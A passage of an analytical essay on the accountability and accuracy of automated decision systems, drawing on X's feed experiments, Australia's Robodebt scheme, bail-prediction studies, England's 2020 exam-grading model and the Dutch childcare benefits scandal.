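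Gauthier and his co-authors worked without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had previously used the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure separately what happens when people start using a ranked feed and when they stop.

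| Change compared with people who did not switch (percentage points) | Switched to ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Share Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they were to the other party. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets than the chronological feed. People who started using the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after leaving it.

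The estimated effect of switching on the algorithmic feed comes from a fairly small group of 580 people who switched and 626 who did not. All of them had been using a non-default feed, so they may differ from ordinary users. The experiment also predates the Grok-based system, and its figures may not hold for X's current feed.

### Why the results differ

The Meta study took ranking away from people who already had it, and Gauthier and colleagues found the same lack of effect when they did this on X. If ranking works partly by changing whom people follow, people still follow the same accounts after it is removed, and the chronological feed shows those accounts' posts. The Meta study could not have detected such an effect because it had no group that started using a ranked feed. Its result is therefore weaker evidence that ranking is harmless than it first appeared.

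The experiments also changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the amount of hostile material and found a change in hostility. Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes the authors, topics and tone all at once, and some of these changes may cancel each other out. Opinions about current news may also be easier to change than party loyalty, as the University of St.Gallen suggests in its summary of the X experiment. X and Facebook also have different owners, users and content. No experiment has yet separated these explanations, though there is direct evidence for the persistence of followed accounts.

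All these results are averages. A woman who used X's ranked feed in 2023 and now holds a different view of Ukraine cannot learn from them whether the feed changed her mind.

### Whether users have reason to object

How much people use a feed is a doubtful measure of what they want. In the X experiment, those who switched to a ranked feed were 5.2 points less likely to cut down their use than those who stayed with the chronological feed, so many people seem content with ranking. But *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a study that asked 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that matched them, because people engage more with what they disagree with. The researchers' alternative, a feed sorted by stated values, might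 show people little except their own tastes.

Ranking may not hold attention consistently. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a simulated switch to a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months examined. In any case, a person can enjoy a feed without being able to see how it works, so popularity doesn't count against the third premise.

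Defenders of ranking also point out that every order is somebody's choice. Even a chronological feed favours accounts that post constantly and those that happened to post just before the user looked. The demand for a neutral feed therefore cannot be met, but that is no reason to keep the chosen order secret. A user can at least check a chronological feed by looking at the times on the posts.

A more practical worry is that disclosure helps manipulators, which may be what X meant by "security reasons" in January 2026. Anyone who knows that a reply counts ten times as much as a like has a reason to write posts that provoke replies. But X published the weights seven months later, which suggests that it thought the risk was tolerable. Secrecy also puts ordinary users at a greater disadvantage than professional manipulators, who can work out much of a formula by running many accounts and comparing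 results.

The worry is more serious for spam filters, where a published cut-off shows spammers exactly what will get through. Even telling spammers that they have been restricted helps them, because they can then open new accounts. The Digital Services Act allows for this by exempting deceptive bulk advertising from the duty to give reasons. Mekić had written about a proposed law, and a notice to him would have revealed very little.

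## Who answers when the system is wrong: Australia's Robodebt

The fourth premise is that nobody answers for the errors of automated decision systems. X admitted one such error, the restriction on Danny Mekić's account, after he took the company to court. The Australian government made a much larger error between 2015 and 2019, when it used a simple calculation to demand money from more than 400,000 people who had received benefits, many of whom owed nothing. Australians call the scheme Robodebt, and it took a class action, a public inquiry and a corruption investigation to work out who was responsible.

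### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court or a parliament, and Bovens (2005) allows that it might even be the general public. A minister who explains a failure to a committee that can do nothing about it meets only part of this definition.

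Accountability can break down when many people contribute to a decision, because each can truthfully point to somebody else. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. It can also break down when an operator blames the software, even though people chose its rules, or makes the affected person prove that a decision was wrong before anyone has shown that it was right.

### How the scheme raised a debt

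Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients with part-time or casual jobs report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office gets its figures from employers, often as a single total for the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had long compared the two sets of figures. When they differed, compliance officers reviewed the files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment, and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information.

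Emilios Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes what replaced these reviews. Kyrou, a judge, was then president of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals. The new process usually ran without any official taking part:

1. The software took the pay that an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period it covered.
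2. It compared the result with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the department told the person to explain the difference.
4. If the person did not reply, or the explanation did not satisfy the department, it treated the averaged figure as real income and raised a debt, with a 10% "recovery fee" on top.
5. It collected the money from the person's current benefits or tax refund, through a repayment plan, or through debt collectors.

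### The averaging error

Suppose a person earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the next 13 fortnights while earning nothing. She reports this correctly. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the whole year, and the software divides it by 26.

| Each fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$1,000 | A$0 |
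| Averaged income | A$500 | A$500 |

The software now attributes A$500 of undeclared income to every fortnight in which she claimed. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$500 would have entitled her to only A$400, so she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights. The department demands A$2,600 plus a fee of A$260, although she owes nothing.

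A$2,600 would be the correct overpayment for someone who had actually earned A$500 every fortnight and declared none of it. Both people have the same annual total, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. Averaging could also understate the overpayments of people who cheated. If someone earned the whole A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights on benefit and did not declare it, the true overpayment under this rule would be A$5,850, more than twice the software's figure.

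The calculation works for people with steady pay. Officials had occasionally used it before 2015, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that pay had been regular. It fails for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

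The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes small differences and does not show how many debts were too high, but it was a strong reason to stop and investigate.

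### Who had to prove what

Robodebt required recipients to disprove an overpayment, typically with payslips or bank statements, whereas officials previously had to find evidence of one. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might need a payslip from a casual job five or six years earlier, perhaps with an employer that no longer existed. The department had legal powers to get the same information from employers, but its officers stopped using them.

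In trials in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed in its budget. The department later announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics took this to mean a 20% error rate. Both figures are misleading because an unanswered letter could end in a debt calculated by averaging, so some of the 80% were errors too.

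In February 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, required an official to handle each case before the department could use averaging to calculate a debt, but the formula stayed the same.

### The people and the money

Before the Royal Commission began, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee called for one in its report *Accountability and justice*. The committee estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

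Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She told the news agency AAP that she then could not afford medical care for her sick daughter (*Revealed*, Canberra Daily, 2026).

The Royal Commission found that the scheme made many people feel like criminals and left them "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. It could be hard to tell how much a debt contributed to any one death, but by July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor. The department had known since 2015 that Rhys Cauzzo, one of those who died, suffered from anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal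 thoughts. The Commission found that his file should have carried a warning that he was vulnerable. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the deaths may have led to reviews of individual cases but never to a review of the scheme.

### The legal advice

Government lawyers had warned against averaging before the scheme began. In December 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and law, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 the department's officials told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law.

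Human Services responded largely by changing the wording. The briefing that Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed in February 2015 still mentioned a need for legislation. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March did not explicitly mention averaging, and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission found that this was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the background.

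The government had another chance to stop the scheme in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined it. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a newer opinion that contradicted it and a false assurance that Human Services had dealt with the concerns. The head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, signed a letter stating that the scheme was operating lawfully. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether any existed. The Ombudsman relied heavily on his letter, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report as evidence that the scheme was lawful. This is a clear case of the problem of many hands, because the departments were relying on an assurance that had come from the government itself.

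### Why tribunal defeats changed nothing

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many of them won. Between 2016 and 2022, according to Kyrou, the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in the circumstances in about 114. Together, that is about one decision for every 800 people against whom the government raised a debt.

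The most important ruling came in March 2017. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered. Carney ruled that averaged income could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law.

The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. A first-tier decision settled only one person's debt and did not bind the tribunal in other cases. The tribunal also kept these decisions private, so later applicants could not know that Carney had already ruled on the same question. The department should have pointed the tribunal to his ruling in later cases, but it did not. Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of appeals, admitted that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read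 key robodebt ruling* (2023).

An appeal would have taken the question to the second tier, which usually published its decisions. The department's lawyers said they had found no legal error to appeal against. But if Carney had made no error, averaging was unlawful, and Bundy accepted at the Royal Commission that failing to appeal amounted to admitting Carney was right. In May 2018 an internal recommendation gave a franker reason for not challenging another decision: doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the government could have prevented the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

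### The court cases and settlements

In 2019 Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient whose debt the department had calculated by averaging her income, sued in the Federal Court, which publishes its rulings. That November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

Katherine Prygodicz, whom the department had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, led a class action that began the same year. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the averaged debts and promised to refund about A$751 million, according to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*. It also agreed to a A$112 million settlement, which the court approved in 2021. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme "a shameful chapter". He thought ministers and officials should have known that averaging was flawed, but he saw little evidence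 that they had known the scheme was unlawful, as North Coast Voices (2021) quotes him.

The Royal Commission then found such evidence, and in September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement. They planned to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. They complained that the government had not made this evidence available in the original case (The New Daily, 2025). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

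The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and refers to "ministerial incompetence". About 125,000 people had registered, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average payment works out at A$3,800. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Because the case settled, no court has tried the allegation of misfeasance.

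### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme could compel people to testify and hand over documents. It reported that it issued 380 notices, obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. In a sealed chapter, it referred Morrison, who had since been prime minister, and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

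The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that, after hundreds of complaints, the commission's inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A new investigation began in April 2025 and reported in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* states that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials while the 2015 cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

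The NACC cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services. The Royal Commission had been harsher on both, finding that Campbell knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the investigation cleared him of misleading cabinet. The two bodies were answering different questions, since the NACC was looking for corruption and an official can fail badly in a duty without being corrupt.

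Nobody faces criminal charges. The anti-corruption commission's power to make people explain themselves produced a fuller account, but key admissions that Withnell and Wilson made to it were not admissible in criminal proceedings. The remaining evidence was too weak, so the commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors.

### A failure of software or of government?

Robodebt needed little more than division and did not involve AI, unlike the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a model learned from data helped to select families for checks. A recipient could have checked the sum on paper if the department had shown it to her. The most damaging secrets were the legal advice and the tribunal decisions, and research into complex models would not have revealed either. The error did not depend on a computer, since the use of averaging rose dramatically from July 2015, a year before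 the online system started, while staff still did much of the work by hand.

The fourth premise also fails in its simple form. People did answer for Robodebt, by name and in public, once an inquiry had the power to question them. But the explanations came six years or more after Carney's ruling or the first warnings, and taxpayers have borne most of the cost. A royal commission will not investigate one lender's wrongful refusal of one person. A more plausible version of the premise is that operators seldom have to answer in time to help the people affected, and that the individuals responsible seldom face serious consequences.

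The government decided to start the scheme without a change in the law, and to continue it after the tribunal rejected it. The best argument for blaming the software is that it made false accusations easy to make in large numbers, which greatly increased the number of people harmed. Officers who had to investigate each file could pursue only so many people, and they had a chance to notice what was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, noticed the problem and raised her concerns with supervisors in early 2016. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017, but the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Staff who understood the problem could not stop the scheme when their managers did not want to hear about it.

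The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies disclose the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts, and proposed changes to the handling of legal advice, to cabinet papers and to appeals. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and can order an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report recurring problems to ministers. Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have confronted the scheme by March 2017. An agency that fears a ruling could still try to cancel the disputed debt before the hearing, which would help that applicant but leave everyone else's debt in place.

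## Whether human decisions are any better

The fifth premise is that software makes worse decisions than people do. Solove's TeachPrivacy blog calls algorithmic predictions about people "fundamentally flawed", but it does not compare them with the predictions that judges, teachers and loan officers make. The premise is weakest on that comparison.

### The case against human judgement

People who decide cases for a living are often inconsistent. Some American courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, so each judge should grant asylum about equally often, yet the rates vary greatly. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this and other research on judges, including evidence that they favour members of their own group, that arbitrary numbers influence them, and that after several similar rulings they sometimes lean the other way, as if the cases had to balance out.

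Judges also describe their own reasoning poorly. In one experiment on bail, a rule that used only two facts best described how about three quarters of the judges decided, and data from two British courts showed a similar pattern. American federal judges say they weigh up to thirteen factors when deciding whether shoppers would confuse two trademarks, but only two seem to affect the result. A judge can therefore sincerely give reasons that had no influence on the ruling.

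Researchers can test a model on thousands of past cases and change one fact at a time, which they cannot do with a judge. But they cannot use this advantage if the vendor keeps the model secret.

### Bail in New York

The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. In New York City, this depends on whether the defendant is likely to miss court, according to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024). Because the question is narrow, the comparison is fairer than it would be for sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence.

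Judges' decisions are hard to compare with a model's because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, just as a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Kleinberg's team could still make a comparison because cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The model can pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because all 90 were actually released, the researchers know how many of the remaining 80 missed court and can compare that number with the strict judge's.

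The strict judges chose badly, jailing extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than only the next riskiest.

To estimate what would happen if the model replaced every judge, the researchers also had to make assumptions about defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, and they tried several. In the simulation, the model reduced crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could do this while narrowing racial disparities.

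The judges' main mistake was to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, did better than they did. It wasn't trained on what defendants did after release, so its advantage probably came from applying the judges' habits more consistently.

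Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same data using weaker assumptions about what judges want and found, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether to replace every decision depended on how one weighs the harm of jail against the harm of crime. The evidence for the model is strong, but it is clearer for replacing some human decisions than for replacing all of them.

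### What happened when judges saw scores

Courts mostly use simpler tools than the New York model. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, calculates its scores from nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record. One way to measure such tools is to pair a defendant who got into trouble after release with one who did not, and count how often the first had the higher score. Studies of pretrial tools find that this happens in 64% to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

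Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the assessment in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a randomly chosen half of first hearings after an arrest, the court official saw the scores and a recommendation either to release the person without payment or to demand cash bail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool influenced decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, officials released 45% without payment when they saw the score and 58% when they did not.

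But these changes made no measurable difference to what happened afterwards. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it. The researchers found no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness either.

They offer two likely explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not another. If that is right, even perfect predictions would have achieved little.

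*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge with the software in a separate analysis of 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decisions differed from the software's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge could not see it, and in about 25% when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation did not make the decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by demanding cash from more people who would have behaved well anyway.

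The researchers also tried Llama 3, a language model, and found it too harsh in the same way. Llama 3 is now old, and they gave it only the facts behind the scores, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file.

Software can also change decisions without improving anybody's predictions. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50%. The likely reason is that judges can point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a violent crime, which protects them whatever the quality of the software's prediction. Whether this influence is good depends on whether judges were too cautious before.

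Some judges do better than the algorithm. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the successful ones seemed to use relevant details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had "at most modest" effects on bail and sentencing, and they find little sign of automation bias among judges.

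The fifth premise is therefore not true in general, because a good model can predict better than many judges. But the claim that courts would do better with software also lacks support. The large gains come from a simulation in which a strong model makes the decisions, while the trial tested a weaker score that judges could ignore.

### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues object more broadly to basing decisions on predictions about individuals. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of the practice, and examined eight in detail. They identify seven recurring flaws that better engineering cannot easily fix.

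| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | Setting higher bail for risky defendants may make them more likely to reoffend |
| The model predicts a substitute for what matters | A health programme chose patients by expected cost instead of medical need |
| New cases differ from the training data | Some places that use the Public Safety Assessment have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data |
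| Some outcomes are hard to predict | Software for predicting sepsis ordered pairs of patients correctly 63% of the time, after its maker had claimed 76% to 83% |
| Accuracy differs between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in the similar Allegheny tool |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Dutch parents wrongly accused of benefit fraud could not get false data corrected |
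| People adapt to the score | A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own |

The Dane County trial supports the first and third rows. The scores worked poorly there, and the bail decisions they informed had little effect on behaviour.

Defenders of prediction can answer that human decision-makers have most of the same flaws. A judge who sets high bail may also make reoffending more likely. Judges use the current charge as a proxy for risk, they cannot know what a defendant will do, and appealing their rulings costs money. If these flaws make a practice illegitimate until someone justifies it, much of what courts and welfare offices did before computers was illegitimate too.

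The flaws in human decisions are a strong answer to the claim that software is worse than people, but Wang and colleagues do not need to make that claim. An early draft of their paper called the practice presumptively illegitimate, while the published abstract says that the practice's flaws "cause it to fail on its own terms". Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and a vendor whose product is none of these cannot defend it by pointing out that judges are flawed too. This narrower claim does not rule out a tool that delivers what its developer promised.

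The two sides may also be closer than their papers suggest. The working paper by Liu and colleagues has 35 authors, including all four of these critics as well as Ben-Michael and Kosuke Imai, who analysed the Dane County trial. The paper treats an automated decision system as an intervention in people's lives, so its effects matter as well as its predictive accuracy. Dane County did roughly what this approach requires by running a trial and measuring the consequences, which most operators have not done.

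### Whether accuracy is enough

Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that a model could lack legitimacy even if it predicted better than any official and led to better outcomes. Legitimacy is the property that gives a public body the right to make decisions that people have to obey. "Algocracy" is his term for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them.

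He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms, he says, reduces both and so threatens legitimacy. More accurate systems make the threat worse because people are more tempted to stop asking how they work.

Danaher thinks people must be able to examine and criticise the factors that tax software, for example, uses to pick out likely evaders, not just know that it does so. He doesn't ask everyone to read code. Trade secrecy, models that learn their own rules, and programs built on top of other programs all make these factors hard to examine.

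Danaher also takes the benefits of automation seriously. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, so a large gain in one may justify some loss in the other. He discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities by leaving less room for officials' prejudices. Danaher does not fully accept this, since programmers can build the same prejudices into software, but he thinks careful design could reduce them. He therefore doubts that people should simply resist such systems.

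Seth Lazar asks what ends power serves, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. He argues that good ends do not excuse improper procedures or an operator with no right to decide. If a company sold a county a bail model as good as the one in the New York simulation, fewer people would go to jail. But if the company had set the threshold for detention, it would also have decided how many missed court dates to accept in order to spare someone a night in jail, and nobody would have elected or appointed it to make that choice.

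One objection is that ordinary bureaucracy fails these tests too. Few people take part in their own tax assessment or could explain the rules behind it, and a judge's reasoning is hard to understand when the judge lists thirteen factors but uses two. A published points score, like the lender's scorecard described earlier, is easier to examine than either. Danaher could accept much of this, because he objects to rule by a small group of experts for similar reasons. But if both software and officials fail these tests, legitimacy gives no general reason to prefer officials.

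Decisions made by complex models are still harder to investigate than those made by people. Robodebt's investigators could put officials under oath and ask why they had ignored legal advice. If a neural network had made the decisions, investigators could question the people who bought and built it, but those people may not know why it flagged a particular person. This is a reason to restrict complex models in decisions that people have to obey, but not to restrict simple scores, which officials can explain if they choose to.

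### England's 2020 exam grades

School grading in England raised questions of both accuracy and legitimacy in the summer of 2020, when the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject. It then used a statistical model to adjust the grades.

Ofqual adjusted teachers' grades because teachers had been generous. At A level, the exams that decide most university places, their grades would have raised the share of students' results at the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Most teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting every grade would have penalised students with stricter teachers.

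For most classes, the model ignored the teachers' grades and used only their rankings. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through the example of a school with 35 students in a subject and 89 in the previous three years:

| Result | Earlier students | Prediction for 2020 | Students out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 7.9% | 3 |
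| C or better | 74.2% | 79.1% | 28 |
| E or better (a pass) | 95.5% | 96.9% | 34 |

The predictions are higher than the past results because this class had done better in earlier exams than the school's previous students. Judging by national patterns, 68.1% of such a class would get at least a C, compared with 62.6% of the previous students, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. Ofqual had earlier results for only 89% of the class, so it added 89% of that difference, or 4.9 points, to the school's past figure of 74.2%.

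It then handed out the grades in order of rank. The top three students got an A*, and the student ranked last failed, because four of the 89 earlier students had failed. A C from her teacher would not have changed this. Her own earlier exam results did not count separately either, because Ofqual used such results only to compare whole groups. A final national adjustment could change the grades of students close to a boundary.

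Small classes needed a different method because a few past results are a poor guide. Ofqual calculated a combined size from this year's class and the earlier ones:

combined size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ students this year + 0.5 ÷ earlier students)

A class of 8 with 24 earlier students has a combined size of 12. Below 15, the model gave some weight to the teachers' grades, and for the smallest classes it used only those grades. This was statistically sensible, but generous teacher grades therefore helped students in small classes more. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their students were more likely to benefit.

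Ofqual reported that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But a student can lose a university place over one grade, and according to press reports at the time, the model had lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades.

Ofqual had tested the model on exam results from 2019. Among schools with at least ten students in a subject, it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But these figures apply only if the ranking of students is correct. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers who had no common standard and no exam to check them against, so the real accuracy was unknown and probably lower.

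According to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), the model changed teachers' A* and A grades more for better-off students and changed lower grades more for poorer students, so it did not simply favour the rich.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, and many protested. The government and Ofqual gave way on 17 August, the date given in the withdrawal notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Students then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

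Defenders of algorithms can fairly say that dropping Ofqual's model made the results less consistent. Students with generous teachers kept their advantage over students with strict ones, and grades were harder to compare with those from other years. If only accuracy and consistency mattered, Ofqual would have had a good case for keeping the model.

But the protesters also had an objection that better statistics would not have answered. An exam gives a student a chance to do better than her school's previous students, and the model took most of that chance away. Lazar's questions help to identify the problem. Ofqual was a public regulator carrying out a minister's instructions, so it had a reasonable claim to decide, and its aim of fairness between schools was a good one. But the way it decided was hard to justify, because a student's result depended heavily on what strangers had achieved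 in earlier years.

### What made the reversal so quick

The Australian government took more than two and a half years to abandon income averaging after Terry Carney ruled against it, while England's grades lasted four days. Visibility partly explains the difference, but publishing the method was probably not decisive. Ofqual had already described the model to schools in July, in a short film and a factsheet, and warned that many students would have at least one grade changed. The full report came out on results day and was far too long and technical for most students to use.

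The results were much easier to understand than the formula. Hundreds of thousands of people received them on the same morning and could compare them with their friends' results and their teachers' expectations. A student who had been predicted a B and got a D could tell that her grade had been lowered, even if she didn't understand how. Robodebt letters arrived separately over several years, so each recipient could easily think the mistake was her own.

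The government also had unusually strong reasons to give way. Scotland had abandoned a similar method a few days earlier, university places depended on a quick answer, and the teachers' grades were ready to use. Ending Robodebt, by contrast, meant refunding hundreds of millions of dollars. Being able to see the decision helped the students, but so did their numbers, their timing and an alternative that cost the government little. A defendant who must pay bail because of a risk score has none of these advantages, even if the court publishes the formula.

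## Whether careful design solves the problem: fraud scoring in the Netherlands

Several of the systems described so far were badly made. Colorado's programmers got the benefit rules wrong, and Robodebt spread a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights. A defender of automation can reply that a well-made system would need no special remedy. The Netherlands is a good place to test this reply because one public body there used a fraud model with little care, and another spent about four years trying to build a fair one.

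### The childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks later whether they qualified. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to choose which new applications to check. The model gave each one a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. The inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

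An input like this can carry past suspicions into new risk scores. If officials had checked foreign parents more closely in the past, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes. A model trained on the results would then rate other foreign parents as riskier, even if they made no more mistakes than anybody else.

The authority also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality. It should have deleted them in 2014, but in May 2018 they still covered more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports the privacy regulator's view that inspectors should not have kept these records or used them to decide whom to investigate.

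The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It normally limits such fines to €1 million per breach but made an exception because this breach was so serious, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. In April 2022 it fined the ministry another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list named 270,000 people, who the regulator's chairman said were "often wrongly labeled as fraudsters" (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). The blacklist was a separate system that also covered taxes, but it included some of the childcare parents (DutchNews, 2022). Both fines were paid with public money, not by individual officials.

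The authority stopped families' benefits and demanded back what it had already paid. Many parents fell into debt, and some marriages broke up. Authorities took some children into care, although it is hard to establish how much the debts contributed in any one case. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government had promised to reassess all these children's files but is not doing so for now. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

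### Victims and compensation

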